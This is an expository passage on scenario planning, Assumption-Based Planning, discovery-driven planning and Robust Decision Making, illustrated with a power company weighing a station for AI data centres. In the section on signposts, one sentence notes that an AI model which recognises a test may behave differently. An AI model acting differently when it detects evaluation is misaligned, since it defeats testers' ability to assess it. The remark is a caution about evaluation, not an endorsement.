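De Geus, who later coordinated planning at Shell, drew a general lesson from this experience in a 1988 article, "Planning as Learning". He argued that the real purpose of planning is to change decision-makers' mental models, and that making plans comes second. According to *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a note on de Geus's website, many colleagues doubted whether "to learn" could describe what senior people in a large company do when they make decisions.

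De Geus (1990), in *Stockton Lecture*, broke a decision into four steps. Managers notice a signal, fit it into their picture of the business, draw conclusions and act. Many psychologists define learning by much the same steps. Everyone who has to carry out a company's decision must go through these steps, because people who have only heard the conclusion tend to carry it out slowly or badly. De Geus found that a major change, such as closing a factory, commonly took 18 months from signal to action, and sometimes five years or more.

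De Geus thought that companies learn slowly because they learn from real decisions. Managers discussing whether to close a factory already fear the consequences, so they bargain, fall back on what worked before, or cut costs and hope the trouble will pass. Airlines train pilots in a simulator before letting them fly passengers, and de Geus wanted managers to have something similar, where they could try out extreme situations before they had to decide anything. In the lecture he says that this made the path from signal to action three times as fast, and in a shorter note, *Scenarios and Decision-Taking*, he says two to three times. He doesn't explain in either place how anyone measured this, so the figure is best read as a practitioner's impression.

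### How planners make a set of scenarios

Methods differ, but an exercise in the Shell tradition usually goes through the following steps, which the power company could complete before its vote.

The planners begin with the board's decision whether to build the station. The board needs to know what could make it regret either choice, and scenarios about "the future of AI" would be too broad to help.

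Next come interviews. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, another essay on de Geus's website, describes how Shell's internal consultants did this. Two interviewers saw each of 15 to 25 people in private, promised anonymity, and chose from seven open questions. They usually began by asking which three questions the person would put to an oracle. Others asked what kept the person awake at night, or what they would like to see on their tombstone. The interviewers then sorted the answers into three lists:

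- jobs that the organisation needed to do, to which interviewees rarely added anything after about the twelfth interview;
- "axioms", which everyone accepted without question;
- dilemmas, in which half the team wanted one good thing and half wanted another that ruled it out.

The axioms are the kind of implicit assumptions that Dewar and colleagues warned about. One axiom at Shell was that the group was only good at big business, which kept managers from considering anything that would start small. At the power company, one might be that large customers never leave. The interviewers read the statements back to the whole team, without saying who had made them, and let the team argue about them.

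The planners then separate what is settled from what is still open. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, people can predict on which days the flood will reach the towns downstream. The power company may know that two of its old stations must close within eight years, but it does not know how much electricity AI systems will need by then or where firms will put their data centres.

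Mistakes at this step are dangerous because once planners call something predetermined, they stop looking at alternatives. Predetermined elements are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Kleiner recalls making four scenarios for an internet company during the dot-com boom. The client ignored the bleak one, in which investment dried up, and later went out of business. Kleiner came to think he should have called that future predetermined. Perhaps it was, but plenty of people have been equally sure of crashes that never came.

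The planners next write a few stories around the open questions. A common shortcut is to combine two possible outcomes for each of two uncertainties into four scenarios. Wack's team in France had tried this with gas supplies and oil regulation, and got only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. Very elaborate stories can be just as useless. In his second article, Wack recalls a futurist who presented six scenarios that were beautifully written but so impenetrable that managers would not have known what to do with them.

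Planners also disagree about how many stories to write. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's methods, reports that he preferred three: one that follows existing expectations and two that describe different worlds. If all three lie on a single scale, managers pick the middle one as the most likely. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell had this problem with sets of three and switched to two in 1989. But if one of the two is optimistic and the other pessimistic, managers may assume the future will fall halfway between them.

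The power company might write three scenarios. In "Full Halls", people use AI so much more that demand for electricity keeps rising. In "Lean Machines", better chips and models cut the electricity needed faster than use grows. In "Gone North", AI booms, but developers build in a colder region with cheaper power. The planners put rough figures on each scenario to check that it is consistent.

Finally, the managers discuss what they would do in each future, without arguing about whether it will happen. De Geus gives an example from 1985, when oil company boards spent many hours discussing whether the price of oil would fall. A well-connected energy consultant told him he knew of no company that had discussed what it would do if the price did fall. By April 1986 the price had dropped from $30 to $10.

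"Gone North" is the most useful of the three stories for the power company. The company's managers had been arguing about how fast AI would grow, but had assumed that any growth would come to their region. They now see that the station could fail even if the optimists are right about AI, so they might ask the developers to sign long contracts before construction begins.

### The scenario that managers already have

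Rafael Ramirez and Trudi Lang, who teach scenario planning at Oxford, now start from the future that managers take for granted. They and their colleagues call this the "ghost scenario" in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. It consists of the usually unwritten assumptions about the outside world that a company's current strategy relies on. The planners pick the few that matter most to the people making the decision and write scenarios that contradict them.

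At Fazer, a Finnish maker of confectionery and bread, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 shared assumptions. Twenty people worked on eight of these in a two-day workshop, and within two months of starting, the team had half a dozen scenarios. Fazer's managers had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions, but a scenario in which the world's countermeasures failed drew their attention to the crops the company depends on.

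Unum, a British employee benefits insurer, found that its executives mostly expected current trends to continue and AI to disrupt jobs moderately. In a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely, and worked out chains of events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. The company ended up with the ghost scenario and three alternatives. Fazer and Unum both used AI language models to help with research and draft the stories, and estimated that this cut production time by 50 percent at Fazer and 40 percent at Unum.

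Starting from the ghost scenario addresses the problem Wack met in 1972, when most managers did not connect the scenarios with their own decisions. But there is little evidence for this approach so far. The article's four authors include a manager from each of the two companies, and they report better strategic discussions rather than better results.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

People can learn from a mistake without questioning the beliefs that led to it. In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people also question the goals and assumptions behind their actions. If the first data centre draws 60 megawatts when the power company expected 100, the company can lower next year's forecast and carry on, which is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would include asking whether it should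 build a station for one kind of customer at all.

According to *The Link between Individual and Organizational Learning* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Argyris and Schön held that people have learned something only when they turn new knowledge into different behaviour that they can repeat. By that standard, most of the managers who enjoyed Shell's presentations in 1972 had not learned from them.

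Burt and Nair studied how a team gets from one kind of learning to the other. For 24 months they followed eight managers of a Scotch whisky producer through a scenario project with four workshops. The managers were optimistic at first, and only 5 percent of their remarks in the first interviews concerned threats. They believed that "whisky is king," as the marketing director put it, because it was scarce and producers therefore had the power in the market.

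Yet the managers already knew several facts that did not fit. Their plants were running at half capacity. They had sold surplus whisky to supermarkets, which bottled it under their own labels and set off a price war. The supermarkets were also using tills and loyalty cards to learn what shoppers wanted. During the workshops the managers put these facts together and saw that power had moved to the retailers. In response, they set up a centre to collect and combine customers' orders so they could plan production better.

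Burt and Nair call the original difficulty a rigidity of imagination. The managers were free to imagine any future, but kept building on the same belief. Experience can strengthen such beliefs. A firm that is good at something does more of it and gets better, which makes alternatives look worse than they are. Managers also tend to credit themselves for good years and blame the market for bad ones, and to pay most attention to what is recent, close by and successful. For these reasons, Burt and Nair think managers have to "unlearn" before they can gain foresight. They use the word to mean loosening one's hold on an assumption without forgetting it.

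The study shows in unusual detail how a team changed its mind, but it had no similar firm without workshops for comparison, and the managers might have learned the same lesson from falling profits. They also replaced "whisky is king" with "information is the new king", which could become just as rigid. Wilkinson and Kupers similarly warn that people start to cling to scenarios once they know them well, which is one reason Shell keeps writing new ones.

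### Can anyone learn from events that have not happened?

Learning normally requires evidence, and an imagined future provides none. A sceptic could say that the whisky managers learned from facts about supermarkets, and that the scenarios were a roundabout way of getting the managers to look at them.

Planners have two ways to gather real evidence. One is to run small trials. The power company could supply a small data centre from hired generators for a year and measure how its demand varies. Govindarajan and Trimble, two business-school researchers, describe how Toyota teaches factory workers to state a hypothesis, set up an experiment and collect data. They think this works partly because the experiments are inexpensive and quick and have clear results. Large ventures are harder to learn from. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategic Innovation and the Science of Learning* describes a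 new business in an undefined industry as a bet lasting several years, in which the company has to guess even who its customers will be. A one-year trial can't show the power company what demand will be in thirty years.

The other way is to watch events, such as the reading on the first data centre's meter or the number of developers who withdraw their applications. This takes little effort, but the evidence may come too late to use, and planners have to decide in advance what to look for.

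Imagining a future cannot replace either of these, and it is no reason to think that future more likely. But it can show people what follows from things they already believe. A mathematician learns something by proving a theorem, even though the theorem always followed from the axioms. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from scenarios, having already seen every implication, but real managers have not. Shell's staff had the 30 percent estimates and the facts about Iran and Saudi Arabia before anyone wrote the three-miracles scenario. The scenario made them notice that their expansion plans needed all the miracles at once. Burt and Nair similarly conclude that the whisky firm's managers gained a better understanding of the present but no knowledge of the future.

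The sceptic is right that scenarios supply no data, but people can still learn from them. Scenarios can also reveal gaps in what a company knows. A manager who tries to explain how the "Gone North" scenario would come about may realise that nobody at the company knows what developers pay for electricity elsewhere, and someone can then find out.

Riel Miller, an economist who promoted this kind of work at UNESCO, calls the ability to use imagined futures well "futures literacy". He says people can imagine a future either to prepare for it or to notice things in the present that their usual expectations hide. In his workshops, participants describe the futures they expect and hope for, work through one built on unfamiliar assumptions, and then return to the present with new questions. The unfamiliar future does not have to be likely. Calling this ability a literacy implies that people can practise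 it and apply it to other problems, which is a much bigger claim than saying that one workshop changed one group's mind.

Imagining possible futures may also help people notice signs of change. De Geus drew on the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar, who proposed that the brain stores the plans it makes for possible futures and uses them to pick out which incoming information matters. De Geus gives the example of a Frenchman driving through London in the rush hour who hears on the radio that workers have walked out at Dover. Most drivers would miss the item, but he notices it because he plans to take the ferry that evening. De Geus inferred that a company with only one plan will miss most signals of change. But Ingvar's hypothesis was about brains, and it may not apply to companies. The same filter could also make people see signs of their favourite scenario everywhere.

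Scenario exercises are risky because a vivid story can feel like evidence. Burt and Nair cite several researchers who argue that these exercises can narrow managers' views and leave a company more vulnerable to surprise. We can learn how often this happens only by comparing people who use scenarios with people who do not.

### Whether the learning lasts

Even a successful planning exercise may not change how managers work afterwards. Shell's internal consultants worked with some 40 operating companies and business units in four years, and were so popular that top management worried that local managers were handing over their responsibilities. *Strategy Reviews as Learning* reports that the reviews led to many difficult decisions, but that people who checked two to three years later found no trace of the more disciplined methods the consultants had taught.

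Leaders can reject a scenario and still begin to discuss its ideas. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs much of America's human spaceflight. In 2005 its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre dominant. But they had begun to discuss the integrator idea, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist.

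The study's lead researcher had worked at NASA for more than three decades, so knew the organisation well but was hardly detached from it. Commercial spaceflight also grew during those years, which would have pushed the centre towards partnerships anyway. The scenarios may have made the change easier for its leaders to accept.

Scenario exercises may teach companies least when someone else requires them. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most said little about how they had built the scenarios or how the results had affected their strategy, and some left much of the work to consultants. Managers at those companies may have learned very little from the exercise, even though it produced a document to show investors.

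## How are the assumptions in a plan found and watched?

The "Gone North" scenario exposed an assumption that the power company's managers did not know they were making, but they came across it more or less by luck. Planners can also take a plan that already exists and search it for assumptions. In 1987 Dewar and Morlie Levin, a colleague at RAND, began working out how to do this for the US Army, which was trying to plan thirty years ahead by extending current trends. Their method, Assumption-Based Planning, has five steps:

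1. Identify the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing or becoming more vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail if that is better.
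5. Define hedging actions, which people take now to prepare for an assumption's failure.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. In the dinner example from Dewar's 2002 book, the host has an unreliable car. Taking it to a garage is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour beforehand whether their car will be free on Friday is a hedging action because it doesn't make the host's car more reliable, but it helps the couple get to the restaurant if the car breaks down.

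### Finding what nobody wrote down

Plans rarely spell out the beliefs about the future they rest on, so planners have to infer them. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for choices in the plan. A promise to train the best soldiers reveals little, since no army would set out to train the worst. A decision to stress attack over defence reveals more, because whoever made it must have believed something about future wars that made attack seem the better choice.

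For the same reason, the method doesn't work well on a wish list. The RAND team tried it on a ranked list of equipment the Army wanted, drawn up before anyone had considered the cost. The list covered almost anything that might happen, so the team found only very general assumptions. The Army had to start giving things up before the list showed what the Army was counting on.

A more mechanical technique came from a study that an Army general requested in 1995. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed examined the Army's concept for how it would operate in the early twenty-first century. They searched the main document for "will", which appeared more than 470 times, and "must", which appeared 93 times. They sorted the sentences they found into claims about the world and actions the Army would take, then tried to join each claim to an action with "therefore".

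Some claims had no matching action, usually because nobody had made a decision yet. In the document, for example, peacekeeping and similar operations were expected to need a lot of people, but nobody had settled where those people would come from. Actions without a matching claim were more revealing. The Army planned to develop better ways to keep its troops from firing on their own side. The researchers inferred two unstated assumptions from this: that soldiers would find it harder to tell friend from foe, and that the public would tolerate fewer casualties.

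The team's final list had 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions. The team confirmed the implicit ones with the people who had written or maintained the concept. The Army sent the whole list to 36 planning offices, and 30 replied. The planners rejected several assumptions that the concept's developers had acknowledged, including that the Army could always force an enemy to fight. They thought this might hold in a conventional war but not in other operations. They also rejected the claim that Asia would need the most attention, which was in the document because one person had suggested it.

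This is decent evidence that outsiders can see things a plan's writers missed. Dewar's book recommends showing outsiders a list of assumptions, with a note that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of, which invites them to add any that seem obvious. In late 2000, for example, Dewar and his colleagues suggested to a manufacturer's head of planning that the firm was assuming the economic boom would continue. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market turned before the firm had finished considering it.

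Planning can also create new assumptions. A company that responds to a cheaper competitor by building a new kind of factory may now depend on interest rates staying low for three years, which didn't matter to it before. Success can hide old assumptions, because people keep following a good plan's procedures long after they have forgotten the reasons for them.

### Choosing which assumptions to watch

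"Load-bearing" has a narrower meaning than "important". The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to fight alongside allies. Dewar and colleagues did not count the assumption that it would have allies as load-bearing, because the Army would operate in much the same way without them. But it would need a new concept if its long-range weapons stopped working.

Whether an assumption is vulnerable depends on how far ahead the planners are looking, since almost anything could fail eventually. The planners list events that would be a change from today, could plausibly happen in that period, and are relevant to the organisation. Relevance can be hard to judge. For example, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but thought it was a curiosity with little relevance to their trade.

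An assumption can also fail in several ways. The Army used to assume that it would keep large forces in Europe. European governments could have asked it to leave, American voters could have demanded a withdrawal, or an enemy could have overrun the continent. Instead, the threat disappeared, which few people would have called the most plausible possibility.

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, leaves this sorting until later. Its training course on assumptions, *Module 2*, teaches analysts to write down current assumptions first, develop scenarios, and then compare each assumption with every scenario. They call an assumption "credible" if it is a sound basis for planning, "uncertain" if it needs more research, and "vulnerable" if they should reconsider it. This is a quick way to summarise a long exercise, but the result depends on which scenarios the analysts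 wrote.

### The Army 21 study

Army 21, the Army's thirty-year planning exercise, was the first full trial of the method. Dewar and colleagues started from a draft of the Army's future doctrine and agreed with its writers on 23 underlying assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They published nine as a sample, and later thought that only the implicit ones in that sample were arguably load-bearing.

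To find events that could overturn the assumptions, the team used a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer separately over several rounds so that no single person dominates. The team asked 16 colleagues, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after thirty years asleep. Knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, they had to guess what the Army now did and how it fought. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions. The team had no answers to give, but the questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, such as whether the United Nations now had enough military power to enforce its decisions.

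The team then matched the questions to the assumptions, and took four assumptions to a three-day workshop:

- The Army would keep a primary role in maintaining stability around the world.
- The United States would at least roughly match any opponent in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility.
- The new doctrine would cover most of what the Army did.
- The Army's long-range weapons would be effective.

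The weapons assumption was fairly easy to monitor. Its signposts were demonstrations of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth, the first deployment of that technology by any army, and its spread to others. Since deployment usually follows a demonstration after a fairly predictable interval, the Army could also use a demonstration to estimate roughly when deployment would come. The main shaping action was to spend enough on research to keep the weapons effective.

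The assumption about the Army's global role was much harder to watch. Participants imagined the United Nations taking over as the world's main peacekeeper, while a weak economy or violent unrest kept the Army busy at home. They tried hard but found no single event that would clearly signal the change. They also preferred this future to the present, so they looked for ways to help the assumption fail, though the Army had little control over it. In response, they designed an army with a small combat force for use abroad, a large reserve for work at home, and a full-time branch to train the reserves.

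Dewar later reported that the Army changed its doctrine to stress keeping America's lead in long-range weapons after the team pointed out how much the doctrine depended on that lead. By 2002 the assumption looked safer than it had in 1987. The study clearly influenced what the Army wrote, but the Army faced no surprise that tested whether it was better prepared, and Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works.

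### Why hedging treats a possible failure as certain

Hedging takes the most work because planners have to write part of a new plan. They suppose that the assumption has failed, decide what they would do, and identify which of those actions they would need to have taken beforehand. Dewar and colleagues use the example of a picnic. Hosts who imagine rain realise that they would want a cleared room, people assigned to carry things, and a barbecue already under the eaves. They should arrange all this in advance, but they can leave the table outside until it rains.

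The hosts can plan for rain without believing that it will rain. If they think only about the 20 percent chance, they may dismiss it and never notice that moving the barbecue takes two minutes. A plan for the average of the two cases would suit neither wet nor dry weather. Once they know what each precaution involves, they can decide whether rain is likely enough to justify it.

Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend writing a scenario in which the assumption has failed, though they say their reasons come more from experience than from logic. Peter Schwartz, who worked on scenarios at Shell, gives an example. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field off Norway, assuming that gas prices would stay high. Its planners imagined a reformed Soviet Union selling cheap gas to western Europe. Shell did not know whether this would happen, but it worked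 harder to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at inflated prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Shell's hedges were well chosen because cutting costs made sense even if prices stayed high. Hedges that help only if the assumption fails are harder to justify to a board.

A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. If the power company publicly looks for other buyers, the data-centre developers may conclude that it doubts them and go elsewhere. Dewar and colleagues suggest that an organisation may have to prepare such hedges in secret or delay them until the shaping action is clearly failing.

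### Signposts that people can trust

A signpost is useful only if people can tell what it means, so Dewar and colleagues require it to be unambiguous and not the result of an attempt to mislead.

Their example of ambiguity is the United Nations taking over from the United States as the world's policeman. One successful peacekeeping mission would not show this, and people could still dispute it even if the United Nations stepped into all of the next seven conflicts. The authors suggest counting each mission as evidence for the change and contrary cases as evidence against it, then judging how much evidence is enough. It is better to settle that amount in advance, because people who like the current plan can always ask for one more case.

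Some signs are meant to deceive. An enemy may send false messages, a robber may wave an unloaded gun, and a buyer may insist that an offer is final when it isn't. In the Army study, the political signposts were hard to fake but ambiguous. The technological ones were fairly clear, but an opponent could stage a demonstration or hide a weapon. People who test AI models have a similar difficulty if a model can recognise the test, because it may then behave differently.

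The power company should be careful with what developers tell it. A developer may apply for power in four regions and intend to build in one. An application is therefore a weak signpost, and a large non-refundable deposit is a better one, because it would be expensive to use one to fake an intent to build.

Dewar and colleagues want planners to name who will monitor each signpost. The people who write a plan may not be the best placed to do this. A signpost becomes a trigger if the planners also tie it in advance to a stated action or review.

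### The five steps at the power company

The power company begins by listing its assumptions. One is that the turbines will produce their rated output, which is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. Another is that a local college will supply apprentices, which could easily prove false without changing the plan. The company can leave both aside. It also needs no signpost for whether the developers control their land, because it can check that now. The table shows the remaining three steps for the other assumptions.

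| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will build in this region | Two of the five applicants withdraw | Offer faster connections to those who pay a deposit | Build a line that can carry power to a neighbouring region |
| Data centres will use the power they apply for | The first one draws under 70 megawatts in the month before the vote | Charge developers for the capacity they reserve | Divide the station into two units and order one at a time |
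| Demand will last for most of the station's life | None before the vote | Ask for fifteen-year contracts with a fee for leaving early | Choose turbines that the company could resell |

To turn the meter reading into a trigger, the board could agree now that a figure below 70 megawatts means ordering only one unit.

### Working back from the required profit

Assumption-Based Planning needs a fairly complete plan to examine, and people starting a new kind of business rarely have one. Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan, two business-school professors, developed discovery-driven planning for them. Their article on it came out in 1995, and a book followed in 2009 (McGrath, 2022, *What Everybody Ought To Know About Planning Under Uncertainty*). MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, that companies launching something new in uncertain times should know from the start that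 their plan is wrong.

McGrath and MacMillan start with the profit that would make a venture worthwhile, then ask what would have to be true to produce it. Companies usually forecast sales first and then calculate the profit, which tempts them to pick a forecast that gives an attractive answer. McGrath notes that the goal need not be profit, and that a social venture could start from its intended effect.

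Suppose the power company's new station would sell only to data centres. With invented numbers, the calculation might run as follows:

- The board wants a profit of $30 million a year.
- Loan payments and other fixed costs are $90 million a year, so sales must bring in $120 million more than the cost of fuel.
- A megawatt-hour sells for $60 and takes $20 of fuel, which leaves $40.
- The station must therefore sell 120 million ÷ 40 = 3 million megawatt-hours a year.
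- A year has 8,760 hours, so customers must draw about 342 megawatts on average.
- If each data centre draws 100 megawatts, the station needs four of them.

The plan looks feasible because five developers have applied, but the station would need six data centres if each draws only 60 megawatts. If each draws 100 megawatts but the price falls to $50, the station would need all five. The calculation shows the board that the plan could depend on the reading from the first meter, though it doesn't predict demand.

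Sometimes simple arithmetic makes a plan look doubtful before anyone tests its assumptions. *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* (Leavy, 2009), a review of McGrath and MacMillan's book, describes their example of a proposed toy shop in Sacramento. Based on rough guesses about prices and margins, the shop would have to sell 20,000 toys a year to earn its owner $250,000, in an area with about 60,000 children under nine.

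The planners then list the assumptions behind the numbers. An article quoted by the Rita McGrath Group recommends putting assumptions near the top if they would kill the project if false or are cheap to test. The planners attach the tests to milestones and release only enough money to reach the next one. The power company could check the land register, then read the meter, then ask for signed contracts before paying for turbines. Leavy compares each payment to buying an option, because it gives the company the chance to continue without obliging it to. At each milestone the managers can also stop, pause or redirect the project. They review the project when they have learned enough or face a large decision, rather than on fixed dates.

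McGrath (2016), in *The Destructive Power of Assumptions*, argues that this would have helped with ventures such as Amazon's Fire Phone, where senior backers' assumptions soon came to look like facts. That may be true, but McGrath chose these ventures after they had failed. Backers of successful products have probably treated assumptions as facts too, so the examples do not show how often doing so ruins a project.

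Discovery-driven planning works best on untested assumptions that people can test, and on projects they can fund in stages. The power company could pass every milestone without learning whether anyone will want the electricity in 2050.

### When an assumption has no signpost

Signs that long-term demand is failing, such as customers not renewing their contracts, will come too late for the power company's vote. Signposts may also be missing because a change comes as a surprise, as the anti-tank weapons did in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, or because the signs are ambiguous or easy to fake.

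Dewar and colleagues give planners a short test for each shaping or hedging action. If planners expect a warning, they ask whether it would leave enough time to act. If they do not, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. They can wait if the answer is yes, but should consider acting now if it is no. A missing signpost is therefore most serious when the response is slow. A company that can hire generators within a week may not need much warning of a small shortage, but one that would need a new power station must start years ahead.

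If a load-bearing assumption has no signpost and the company couldn't respond in time to its failure, the company can't rely on watching. It has to shape events to protect the assumption, hedge against its failure, or choose a different plan.

Shaping is risky without a signpost, because the company cannot see whether it is working. A long contract with a leaving fee partly avoids this, since the company gets paid even if the customer no longer wants the power. The company then relies less on the customer's continued demand, which it cannot watch, and more on the customer's ability to pay, which it can follow in the customer's accounts.

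Hedging prepares the company for a failure it will not see coming, but the company may have to keep paying for the hedge. A signpost can show when a danger has passed. Without one, the managers won't know when they can stop paying, and after several quiet years somebody will want to cut the expense anyway.

The company can also look for a plan that does not rest on the assumption. Dewar and colleagues give the example of George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Planners had been unsure how to carry a war into Soviet territory, and under containment they no longer needed to know. The power company could build a smaller station that only replaces the two old ones it must close and supplies its existing customers, whose demand has a long record. That plan would have its own assumptions, and if the data centres did come, the company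 might lose their business.

### Where the method falls short

A thorough search can produce too many assumptions. Dewar and colleagues set no limit but say that 2,000 is clearly too many. Even ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 different combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), so they examine each failure separately unless planners can show that a particular combination matters.

Considering assumptions one at a time is practical, but it can hide the worst cases. If investment in AI collapsed, demand for electricity would fall and some developers would go bankrupt. Their fifteen-year contracts would then be worth little just when the company needed them. A planner who considered lost demand and bankruptcy separately might think the company was safe in both cases.

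Planners can shorten the list by dropping assumptions that seem unlikely to fail or would do little damage if they did. But this can remove an assumption that later fails. Planners could easily have dropped the assumption that the Soviet threat in Europe would persist, for example. Dewar and colleagues advise keeping as many assumptions as possible and involving senior leaders in any cuts.

Senior leaders have interests of their own, though. At the power company, the manager who would run the new station is unlikely to be the first to suggest that it isn't needed. The authors recall that the Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare in the 1920s, and that only the political skill of some officers kept it alive. They hope an open list of assumptions will give dissenters a proper way to make their case, but accept that an organisation may want to review its most sensitive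 assumptions in private.

In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, Iley and Bil examined the method for companies that maintain aircraft, ships and other equipment for decades. They criticise it for having no explicit step for finding the causes of failure. This seems unfair, because in their 1993 report Dewar and colleagues ask planners to record the different ways each assumption could fail. Iley and Bil's other complaint, that nothing makes people review the assumptions after planning ends, is stronger. Dewar and colleagues expect planners to return to the list in each planning cycle, but a power station may remain in use through several generations of planners.

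Assumptions that everyone shares are the hardest to find. Policy Horizons Canada gives the example of analysts who expected many job openings because the baby boomers would soon retire. Most never questioned the belief that people retire in their early sixties, and they were surprised when many boomers kept working. Outsiders may notice such a belief but not know the organisation well enough to see where its plans depend on it, while people who know the organisation well are more likely to share the belief.

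Even when somebody speaks up, the others may not listen. Dewar's book opens with a group of American officers in 1940 trying to think of events that could lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it.

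## How can a plan be chosen without agreed probabilities?

The power company's board now has a list of assumptions and some hedges, but it still has to choose a plan. The standard way is to multiply what each plan would yield in each future by that future's probability, add up the results for each plan, and choose the plan with the highest total, called its expected value. But the board members disagree about how likely the data centres are to come. Researchers have developed several ways to choose without such agreement, and the best known begins by looking for the futures in which each plan fails.

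### Stress tests in place of predictions

Robust Decision Making, or RDM, grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of combat. When Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there. Sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to use the time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use such insight was. Robert Lempert, who tells this story in the textbook by Marchau and colleagues, thinks the sceptics asked the wrong question. A model that can't predict a war might still help a commander decide which forces to bring, by showing which choices go badly under which assumptions.

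Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built a planning method on this idea. An RDM study usually goes through five steps, often more than once:

1. Frame the decision. The people involved list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties, and how these affect one another. Analysts usually put the last part into a computer model.
2. Run each plan through many futures. Here a future is one combination of values for everything uncertain in the model, and there may be thousands of them.
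3. Find the conditions in which each plan fails.
4. Revise the plans to deal with those failures, and run them again.
5. Show the trade-offs between the plans that remain, and let people choose.

RDM borrows the search for load-bearing assumptions from Dewar and colleagues, who mostly examined them one at a time. A computer can run thousands of combinations of assumptions overnight. But the power company will see the danger of an AI slump that also bankrupts its customers only if someone has put the link between the slump and the bankruptcies into the model.

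### How scenario discovery finds the failures

A board cannot use a table of several thousand results until someone finds a pattern in it. Analysts do this with scenario discovery, in which an algorithm finds a short description of the futures where a plan fails.

Suppose the power company runs its largest plan through 1,000 futures and the plan loses money in 300. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with an imaginary box around all 1,000. For each uncertain quantity, it tries cutting off a thin slice of futures at either end of the range, such as the 5 percent with the most data centres or the 5 percent with the cheapest fuel. It keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats the process on the smaller box, according to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software package that includes the algorithm.

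If the 50 futures with the most data centres include only 2 failures, cutting them raises the share of failures from 30 percent to just over 31. That is a small gain, but after nearly thirty such cuts the box might hold 240 futures, with the plan failing in 210 of them, or 88 percent. Those 210 are 70 percent of all the plan's failures. The box's edges describe these futures as ones in which fewer than three data centres open and electricity sells for less than $55 a megawatt-hour. The other 90 failures have some other cause, and the analysts can run the search again on those.

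The analysts still have to decide when to stop cutting. A smaller box would contain fewer successes but miss more failures, and a third condition might improve accuracy while making the result harder to explain. They also chose what counts as failure and how widely to vary each quantity. If they never let the price fall below $55, they cannot learn from the algorithm that low prices are dangerous.

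*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) calls the resulting group of futures a scenario. Shell's planners began their scenarios with the oil business, whereas these analysts begin with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) points out that people can then use the scenario's description to design a hedge. The power company could respond to its two conditions by asking developers for contracts with a minimum price.

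### The Colorado River

One of the largest applications of RDM concerned the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the south-western United States. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year among seven states, and a later treaty entitles Mexico to another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river with them, began a study of whether the river could meet these demands until 2060.

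Marchau and colleagues describe how the analysts combined many possible river flows with six projections of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs to produce 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from past measurements, some from evidence about the climate before measurements began, and some from climate models. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

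Scenario discovery found that, under existing management, the lake was in danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the driest eight-year period averaged less than 13 million. The managers could not dismiss these conditions as a product of climate models, because the historical record contained such conditions too.

The planners then put together four packages of measures, including water conservation, reuse and desalination. In the model, a manager adopted the next measure on the list only when the reservoirs or the recent flow dropped below a set level, rather than on a fixed date. If the river's supply declined, the two packages that best protected the lake would cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year by 2060. A package that gave more weight to the environment would cost about $5 billion a year but protect the lake less well.

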